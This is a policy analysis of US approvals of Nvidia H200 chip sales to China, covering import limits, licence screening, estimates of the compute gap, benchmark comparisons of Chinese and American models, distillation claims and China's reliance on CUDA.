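Chinese officials also treated training and inference differently. In July they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report by The Information that AsiaOne cites. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, they wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors. This would let Chinese developers train on the H200, which domestic chips have yet to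 match for that purpose, and reserve much of the growing inference demand for Chinese chipmakers.

The Financial Times reported in August that Beijing wanted each company to keep most of its US allowance of up to 100,000 chips in Hong Kong, outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware, Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them. Until Beijing lets them into the mainland or their owners find power elsewhere, the chips will add little to the computing power China can use.

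Chinese companies still wanted the H200. By the end of October, a server with eight of the chips cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Small quantities reached the mainland through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and meet the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These figures are for orders, not deliveries. But customers in China and Hong Kong already accounted for about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October, while the H200 and related chips brought in only about 2 percent, so most of those customers' spending went on other products.

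Beijing's limits are enough to explain why Nvidia stopped shipping, since it had little reason to add to 600,000 chips that couldn't cross the border. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told CNBC that Beijing's import restrictions had held down sales. Politics in Washington may also have played a part, as members of Congress were calling for a tougher line on China. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

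### How well officials screened the buyers

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to China's military. Chris McGuire, the former official who had criticized the H200 decision, called it "astonishing" that such companies got over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China". He questioned in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. His percentage is right for approvals, since the four companies' licences cover 272,000 of the 879,868 chips, but the records don't show that those chips were sent.

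The Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited by Inquisitr. The January rule bars military users, as the export regulations define them, and companies on the Commerce Department's own trade blacklist, but it doesn't refer to the Pentagon's list. BIS could therefore approve a sale to Alibaba without breaking its rule. McGuire's criticism applies at least as much to the rule, which lets one department approve sales of advanced chips to companies that another department links to the Chinese military.

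BIS's approval of New Matrix, which it allowed to build H200s into AI servers, is harder to defend. In November, reporters from The New York Times went to the company's registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, and found an empty grey shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The building's directory didn't list the company, which was 17 months old and had little online presence. Their account also appeared in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi, Trump yönetiminden vizeyi alan Çinli şirketlerin* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026).

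Company records tied New Matrix's owners to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity fund that the United States had put on its trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts thought companies connected to the fund might have set up New Matrix as a front, though this was a guess that no government had confirmed, according to 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. The Times had reported in September that the address of another approved company, Maginfra, also led to an empty office. People who run the two companies have links to businesses under American sanctions for supplying China's military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

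Nobody has shown publicly that Maginfra or New Matrix diverted a chip, and an empty office doesn't prove smuggling. But someone could have checked the address before approving the licence, without access to a secure data centre or to Chinese intelligence. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times she had "a ton of concerns" about whether the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing the necessary checks. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House committee, called both companies "fake companies" and suspected they were "smuggling fronts". Neither company replied to CNBC's questions.

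The committee also found that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Both companies stand to gain from a low rating, so it is weak evidence of safety unless officials checked it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on anyone seeking case-by-case review. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. Nvidia said that BIS had authorised its few shipments, and that the approvals took more than six months and came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". AMD said it complies with the export laws. On November 18, the day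 before the committee released its records, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott announced that Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had agreed to testify.

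## How chip sales change the gap in computing power

The case against selling chips to China starts by adding up China's compute, which comes from four sources: chips made in China, legal imports, chips diverted there in violation of American rules, and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. The gap is American compute divided by that total. On middle estimates from early 2026, delivering all 879,868 approved chips would narrow the gap from about 5.4 times to about 4.1 times. This reduction is equivalent to losing roughly one and a half to two and a half months of lead. The licensed chips Nvidia had sold by late October were equivalent to less than a week.

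### What each chip can do

Processing speed usually limits training and the first stage of inference, in which the chip reads the user's prompt. Memory bandwidth usually limits the second stage, in which the chip writes the answer. Price matters for both training and inference because it determines how many chips a buyer can afford.

The table compares five chips, using figures taken or derived from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The Ascend 910C was Huawei's best chip at the time. The B300 is the flagship of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the B30A is the reduced version that Trump's advisers talked him out of selling.

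| | H20 | Ascend 910C | H200 | B30A | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 8 bits (trillion operations a second) | 296 | about 1,500 | 1,979 | about 2,250 | 4,500 |
| Speed at 4 bits | none | none | none | about 6,750 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | about 3.2 | 4.8 | about 4 | 8.0 |
| Price (H200 = 1) | about 0.3 | about 0.9 | 1 | 0.8–0.9 | 1.6–1.8 |

The prices are rough. For the H20, the comparison is between its sale price of about $11,500 and the cost of an H200 in China in late 2025, just under $40,000 including its share of a server.

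The H20 is by far the slowest of the five but has more memory bandwidth than the 910C. The H200 beats the 910C on both measures. The real difference is probably larger, because Huawei's software is prone to faults that are hard to fix, especially in big clusters.

American companies have faster chips than the H200, but they also pay more for them. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 offers about 70 percent of the B300's 8-bit speed per dollar and similar memory bandwidth per dollar. A training cluster of H200s would therefore cost about 50 percent more than an equally fast cluster of B300s. The institute estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost about 20 percent more. The Chinese government could cover much of the extra cost in either case with subsidies.

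Nvidia advertises a much wider gap, with Blackwell systems up to 30 times faster than the H200 at inference. The Institute reduced this to about 1.7 times the performance per dollar by removing a factor of 2 for 4-bit arithmetic that AI companies weren't yet using at scale, 3.5 for faster links between chips, and 2.5 for the H200's lower price. The adjustment for links is open to question because it assumes Chinese engineers could connect H200s in large groups, as Nvidia once advertised, although Nvidia now supports groups of only eight. Industry experts told the Institute that without those links, the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times worse value than Blackwell for typical large models.

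Arithmetic in 4 bits could also become more useful for training. The B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the H200 and the 910C can't calculate in 4 bits. In December 2025 the Institute knew of no frontier developer using the format to speed up large training runs. If American companies learned to do so, the H200's value for training would fall to about a fifth of the B300's, and selling it to China would reduce the American lead by less.

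Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the new policy would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This measures the change in the limit on a single chip. The effect on the gap in computing power between the United States and China depends on how many chips China gets.

### How much compute China has

Analysts add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak speed at 8 bits by that of Nvidia's H100. In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria used this unit to estimate China's total computing power in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology.

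| Source of compute | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Rented foreign chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first two rows are the most reliable, because Zakaria could take much of the data from company reports. He estimated diverted and rented chips by running simulations based on court cases, press reports and known data centres. After news broke of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, his median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

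Other estimates are compatible with his total but don't narrow it much. ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, who calculated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their models and also got 2.8 million. Corvino warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a higher median of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

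Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Zakaria's total is much higher, at about 14 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch estimates for the whole world. The two figures measure different things, and someone arguing over whether the controls work can make China look weak or strong by choosing between them.

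The H100e also understates China's capacity for inference, because it doesn't account for memory. Zakaria counts the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought as only 224,000 H100e, but by memory bandwidth they are worth about 1.7 million H100s. China's shortage of compute is therefore more severe for training than for inference.

### Adding the approved chips

An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100e. If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, they would add about 880,000 H100e. AMD's comparable chip is somewhat faster, but even if every approved chip were as fast as the January rule allows, the total would be just under 1.2 million H100e.

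*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch's data to estimate that the main American cloud providers hold about 16 million H100e. The next table subtracts Zakaria's low, middle and high figures for chips rented to Chinese companies, because American companies can't use those chips while they are rented out. It assumes that American companies own all the rented chips. The table shows American compute as a multiple of China's before any H200 sales and after three volumes of sales. The smallest volume, 65,000 chips, is the midpoint of the estimate of how many chips Nvidia sold for $2.4 billion. The largest, 3.4 million chips, is the number that companies asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

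| China's compute before sales | No sales | 65,000 sold | 879,868 approved | 3.4 million requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 1.8 million H100e | 8.6 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Middle: 2.8 million | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| High: 4.8 million | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The chips delivered so far barely change the gap. The approved volume would narrow it noticeably, and the requested volume would cut it by more than half on the middle estimate. Each extra chip matters more when China has less compute, so anyone who believes the controls have worked well should also expect large sales to narrow the gap more.

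These figures probably overstate how much the approved chips would narrow the gap, because so many H200s are still in storage in Hong Kong. Legal chips may also replace smuggled or rented ones, since a company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. If a third of the approved chips only replaced others, the middle ratio would fall to about 4.4 instead of 4.1.

Renting could change the totals more than the licences do. A South China Morning Post report, cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put China's remote access at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase is twice the number of approved chips. No public record shows how much Chinese companies rent, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is a theoretical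 ceiling, at which Chinese companies would already have access to more compute than American ones.

### Forecasts of unrestricted sales

The best-known forecasts show sales causing a much larger change. The Institute for Progress published its H200 scenarios the day before Trump announced the sales. It estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. It had earlier estimated that B30A sales would reduce the US advantage from 31 times to less than 4, and in the most aggressive case would give China an advantage of 1.1 times.

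These ratios start higher than the 5.4 in the table because they cover only one year's new chips. They leave out the compute China already owns and what it rents abroad, and their starting point assumes no smuggling. China's own factories make so few advanced chips that almost any large import changes a one-year ratio sharply. One-year ratios are therefore better for judging where the gap is heading than for measuring how much compute each country can use today.

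The H200 scenarios also assume that China spends as much on H200s as it would have spent on B30As and gets 70 percent as much compute for its money. They include up to $15 billion in government subsidies and continued smuggling of some Blackwells. The nine scenarios vary how much China wants to buy and whether factories can expand to meet the demand. The results also depend on how much American companies benefit from 4-bit arithmetic.

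The most important assumption was that nobody would limit the number of chips sold, but both governments did. The Institute had expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s because China had no competing chip and hadn't restricted their import. Chinese customs officers began blocking the chips about a month later.

The Institute's forecast of demand holds up better. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Institute expected China to buy more than 2 million chips over the following year if exports were unrestricted. Companies later applied to sell 3.4 million. Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, but demand on that scale still makes the Institute's scenarios a reasonable guide to what could happen if both governments lifted their limits.

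### From compute to months

A ratio of computing power can be turned into time if compute grows at a steady rate. Suppose effective compute, which counts both new chips and software that gets more out of each chip, grows by a factor g every year. If America has R times as much as China, China is where America was 12 × ln R / ln g months ago, where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying China's compute by m divides R by m, so it shortens the lead by:

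months lost = 12 × ln m / ln g

Doubling China's compute (m = 2) shortens America's lead by 6 months if compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4), and by 3.6 months if it grows tenfold (g = 10). The loss is smaller when growth is faster because China would have doubled its compute sooner anyway.

Counting hardware alone, g is around 3 or 4. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The combined capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Leading companies have expanded faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching the equivalent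 of 1.7 million H100 chips. If software also tripled what each chip could do every year, g would be around 10.

Starting from the middle estimate of 2.8 million H100e, the formula gives these losses:

| Chips reaching China | Months lost at g = 4 | Months lost at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 879,868 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 3.4 million | 6.9 | 4.1 |

By the same estimate, the whole American lead in compute is about 15 months at g = 4 and 9 months at g = 10. The approved chips would remove about a sixth of that lead in either case.

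The formula assumes, as the Council on Foreign Relations argues, that a lack of compute is what holds China back. If Chinese developers were also short of electricity, data or experienced researchers, extra chips would speed them up less and the loss would be smaller. More chips would let Chinese companies test more ideas, as well as train and run more models. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, rather than for training or running its public models.

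National totals don't show how chips are divided among developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about 60 percent as much compute as Zakaria's estimate for all of China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China, and put its compute at roughly 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, a giant data centre in Tennessee. The biggest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so 100,000 H200s could do more for China's best model if one developer had them all than if they were spread among dozens of buyers. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats every chip in the country as equally useful.

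A single delivery also matters less as China's other compute grows. If that compute doubled to 5.6 million H100e, then at g = 4 the 879,868 chips would shorten the American lead by about 1.3 months instead of 2.4. Exporters would have to keep increasing their shipments to keep the lead that short. A policy that releases better chips every year is therefore a bigger concession than one large sale.

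### Whether American buyers lose a chip for each one sold

Critics of the sales also argue that every chip sold to China is one fewer for an American buyer. The Institute for Progress limits this claim to times when supply is constrained. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both Hopper and Blackwell processors with its 4-nanometre process. Both need high-bandwidth memory, and the H200 uses the same type as the newest Blackwells. Both also need advanced packaging, the step that mounts the processor and memory together. When any of these runs short, an order for H200s can displace an order for Blackwells.

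Defenders of the sales can argue that older chips are made on production lines with spare capacity. This is unconvincing for the H200 and Blackwell, which share much of their supply chain. The argument becomes more plausible as Nvidia moves to Rubin, whose newer manufacturing process and memory could free some of the older lines. But packaging would still be a shared bottleneck, and memory companies can shift much of their capacity between types.

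Nvidia still seems to consider supply valuable enough to reserve far in advance. Its purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing. Scarce capacity would explain the increase, but so would plans to grow quickly. Large orders can also persuade suppliers to build more factories, so Chinese demand might eventually increase the supply for everyone. That takes years, so it doesn't help an American company waiting for chips now.

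Blocking sales of chips that already exist, such as the H200s in Hong Kong, wouldn't free up memory or packaging to make Blackwells. American buyers would gain only if Nvidia brought those chips back and sold them in the United States.

Even if every chip made for China displaced production for American buyers, the American loss would narrow the gap less than China's gain. If memory supply limits production and bandwidth is a rough guide to how much memory each chip uses, an H200 takes the memory needed for 0.6 of a B300, or about 1.4 H100e of computing power. Making 879,868 H200s for China would then deprive American buyers of about 1.2 million H100e. On the middle estimate, the American advantage would fall from 5.4 times to about 3.8 times, compared with 4.1 times if American buyers lost nothing.

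## What restriction has done to Chinese AI so far

After four years of American controls, China's best AI models trail America's by four to eight months, according to most measurements from 2026. Chinese companies have had more trouble running their models for large numbers of customers than building them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the controls, because Chinese developers kept using American chips they had bought earlier, smuggled or rented abroad. American companies also accuse them of training on the outputs of American models.

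### How far behind Chinese models are

The lowest estimate comes from Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and honorary fellow at the Asia Society. His *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the lag at "roughly two to three months", down from 12 to 14 months, but gives no method or source. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April that the lag was "several months or more" (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

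The other estimates come from organisations that test models. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined by then. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured models' hacking skills, and Clark (2026) quotes the results in *Import AI 465*. Some of these tests compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which customers can use only through a company's service. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these tests also roughly compare the two countries.

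| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin | Chinese and American frontier models, spring 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Clark, quoting AISI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | about 8 months |

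CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty from the results, then puts capability on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro in score was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

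On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag was only about two months. On public science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has kept private, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, and the questions may leak into its training data, so private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. Outsiders can't check private tests, though CAISI did choose its tests before it saw the results.

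Some reports give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent, while The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gave Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 percent. These percentages are differences in test scores, and when both models score near the top of the scale, a small difference can mean a long lag in time.

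Epoch AI's index can yield two different estimates of how far open-weight models lag. Since January 2026 the best of them have been four months and 8 points behind. But Epoch AI also found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The best closed models may have improved faster than usual in 2026, which would help explain the difference. The timing of the measurement may also matter, since the lag is shortest on the day a new open model comes out and then grows until the next one.

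In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, and many people thought China had closed the gap with American AI. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 had beaten the top American models at front-end coding, which is work on the visible part of websites and apps. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

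Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found K3 much weaker at hacking than the best American models, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models 28.5. A broader measure also suggests that K3 was not an unusually large advance. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

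### Too few chips to serve everyone

Three days after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. It said demand was close to its capacity limit and that its GPUs "are feeling it" (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models.

Other Chinese companies have had similar trouble. After Zhipu (Z.ai) released its GLM-4.7 model in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and the company limited new sign-ups for its coding service to 20 percent of the previous daily number. DeepSeek's service often slows down or fails. Both reports come from an Asia Society commentary that favours tighter controls. It also cites unnamed Chinese AI executives who call computing power the one bottleneck on their global competitiveness.

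Any company can run out of capacity after a popular launch, and American customers wait for chips too. Beijing has added to the shortage by keeping most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland. Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But money can't be the whole explanation, because in October 2026 Chinese buyers were paying three times the previous year's price for H200 servers and still couldn't find enough chips.

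A chip shortage limits using a model more than building it. A developer can build one strong model by devoting most of its chips to it for a few months. Running the model takes more chips as customers are added, and agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, need far more than chatbots do. In the simulated network attack, testers let a model process up to 100 million tokens, or small pieces of text, in each attempt, as much as 200,000 chatbot answers of 500 tokens each. A country could therefore nearly match its rival on benchmarks and still run far fewer agents.

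Benchmarks don't measure this second gap. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, so its eight-month figure describes how good the model is when the tester supplies the hardware. It doesn't show how many copies Chinese companies could run.

Some evidence also suggests that a chip shortage would slow the development of new models. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to chips in foreign data centres, people familiar with the company told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A new American rule on remote access threatens that supply. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's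 K3.

This is more direct evidence than an overloaded server because it links particular chips to one company's schedule. But it is a forecast from unnamed insiders, and Moonshot may find other chips. Moonshot has already rented more computing power in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips.

### Doing more with less

Critics of the controls often point to DeepSeek as proof that scarcity made Chinese developers more inventive. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. R1 scored 139 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini (137) and o1 (143), two reasoning models released in the previous four months. R1 also seemed very cheap, because DeepSeek had reported a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, the model it built R1 on.

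Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told Congress in 2025 that the figure was based on a price of $2 an hour for Nvidia H800 chips, which works out at about 2.8 million chip-hours. It covered only the final successful run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and the cost of serving users. DeepSeek could buy the H800 legally until October 2023. R1 is good evidence that DeepSeek's engineers were skilful, but we can learn little from it about what they could have done without American chips.

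Chinese developers have still made real gains in efficiency. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4.0 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released ten months later, took about 4.2 × 10^24 and scored almost 6 points higher. GPT-5 scored 5 points more than Kimi K2 Thinking, using roughly 16 times as much training compute, although Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

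Chan described several methods behind these gains. One is to divide a model into many parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" reduces the work of reading long documents by comparing each new token with only some of the earlier ones, whereas a standard model compares it with all of them. Developers can also store weights less precisely. Kimi K2 Thinking stores many of its weights in 4 bits each, which takes a quarter of the memory of 16 bits.

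American developers use such methods too, though Chan thinks Chinese laboratories rely on them more because they have fewer chips. The methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Chinese companies often publish their techniques in detail, so an American company can adopt a good one and run it on many more chips to reach a higher level.

The scores from late 2025 fit the idea that efficiency had reached a limit. Between July and December, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released models that scored about 145 on Epoch's index. The best American score rose from 147, for OpenAI's o3 in April, to 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. Half a year is too short to prove a limit, and later Chinese models were better. But K3, which was much larger than its Chinese rivals, reportedly depended on Nvidia chips abroad.

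### Chinese models on other people's chips

Chinese open-weight models have spread widely despite the chip shortage. Developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them, according to Graylin. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best.

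This is evidence that the controls haven't kept Chinese AI out of world markets, but it is weaker evidence that China has enough computing power, because an American company that runs Qwen in its own data centre supplies the chips. Giving away the weights lets a Chinese developer reach far more users than it could serve itself, so a shortage of chips may encourage it. Giving them away also brings in less money. Chan noted that American companies, which mostly charge for access to closed models, earn far more.

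### Learning from American models

Chinese developers may also have saved compute through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the experiments behind the stronger model without having to run them itself. Distillation can therefore narrow a benchmark gap even when the gap in compute stays the same.

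American officials and companies say Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". In September 2026 Anthropic said that almost 200 million exchanges with its Claude models appeared to come from distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited its own improvements to the model's design.

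The Decoder argued that K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. This is plausible because American companies' public models usually refuse to write attacks, so they would provide few examples to copy. But a developer with too little compute might also do worst on long, difficult tasks, so the results don't show how Moonshot trained K3.

Graylin doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress. He notes that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that laboratories everywhere distil models, including their own. That output is a sign of real ability, but it isn't evidence of how a company trained a particular model. Chan made a more persuasive argument to Congress. He said the distillation campaigns were serious, but that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories had published innovations American researchers recognised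 as genuine.

A delay at Zhipu suggests that distillation matters at the frontier. The company planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. If those safeguards keep working, China's lag could grow even with no change in its chip supply.

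### What might have happened without controls

Graylin argues that the gap shrank while Washington was tightening its controls, so denying China chips doesn't preserve a lead. The Asia Society commentary argues that the controls are working, because overloaded servers and reliance on foreign data centres are the effects they were meant to have. Both arguments depend on how Chinese AI would have developed if China could have bought every chip it wanted, which nobody can observe. Chinese models might have caught up completely, or they might be about where they are now if a lack of money or research skill was holding them back.

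The controls also took effect slowly, because the H800s and H20s that Chinese companies had bought legally kept working after the rules changed. ChinaTalk estimated that only about a third of China's computing power came from Chinese-made chips.

Some restricted chips probably also reached Chinese developers. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that Chinese companies may not buy. He said the company had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. CTV News reported that BIS was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had obtained advanced chips illegally.

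The past four years therefore tested partial restriction. Supporters of denial can reasonably say that China stayed close because it still had American chips, and that stricter enforcement would widen the gap. Opponents can reply that any real policy will leak. China's lag in models is shorter than the American lead in compute, which the middle estimate put at 9 to 15 months. Efficient methods, distillation and concentrating chips on a few models could each explain part of the difference, but nobody has measured how much.

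These causes may be hard to separate in the next Chinese releases too. Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. If it does, it will be difficult to tell whether Moonshot lacked chips or model outputs to train on, because it is losing access to foreign chips at the same time as Anthropic and OpenAI are making their models harder to copy. Moonshot has reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

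## Whether sales keep China dependent on American chips

Chinese developers still tend to choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, and supporters of sales want to keep it that way. They argue that Chinese companies that can buy good Nvidia chips will keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei would then get fewer orders and learn less from demanding customers. Its chips would stay behind Nvidia's, and China would go on depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

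The argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips had become weak by late 2026. Huawei could sell every chip it made, so American sales took few orders from it. Its output depended mainly on its supply of memory and chipmaking machines, which Washington restricted under other rules. Sales could still deprive Huawei of software experience, but Beijing limited imports of the H200, and DeepSeek had already done much of the work of adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

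### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

Most AI developers program chips through a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks a model into standard operations and runs each one with a kernel, a small program tuned for one kind of chip. Nvidia and its customers have been writing CUDA kernels since 2007. Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind. A developer who moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to make up for whatever CANN lacks, which may not be worth the trouble even if the chips are cheaper.

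*Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a technical report on a model that interprets and generates images, describes such a move. One line at the start of each program redirected calls meant for Nvidia chips, so the developers didn't have to change them one by one. Other parts took more work. The component that produces the images relied on a software library that doesn't exist for Ascend, so the developers had to rebuild it with Huawei's own kernels. They also rebuilt the code that runs the 256 experts in each layer of the model. They then trained and ran the model entirely on Ascend chips.

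A skilled team can evidently manage the move, but keeping up with Nvidia's software afterwards takes continuing work. Many companies serve their models with vLLM, an open-source program that handles many users' requests at once. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), the Ascend version is separate, fast-changing code that replaces large parts of the original. It supports only some of the features available with CUDA, and these vary by release.

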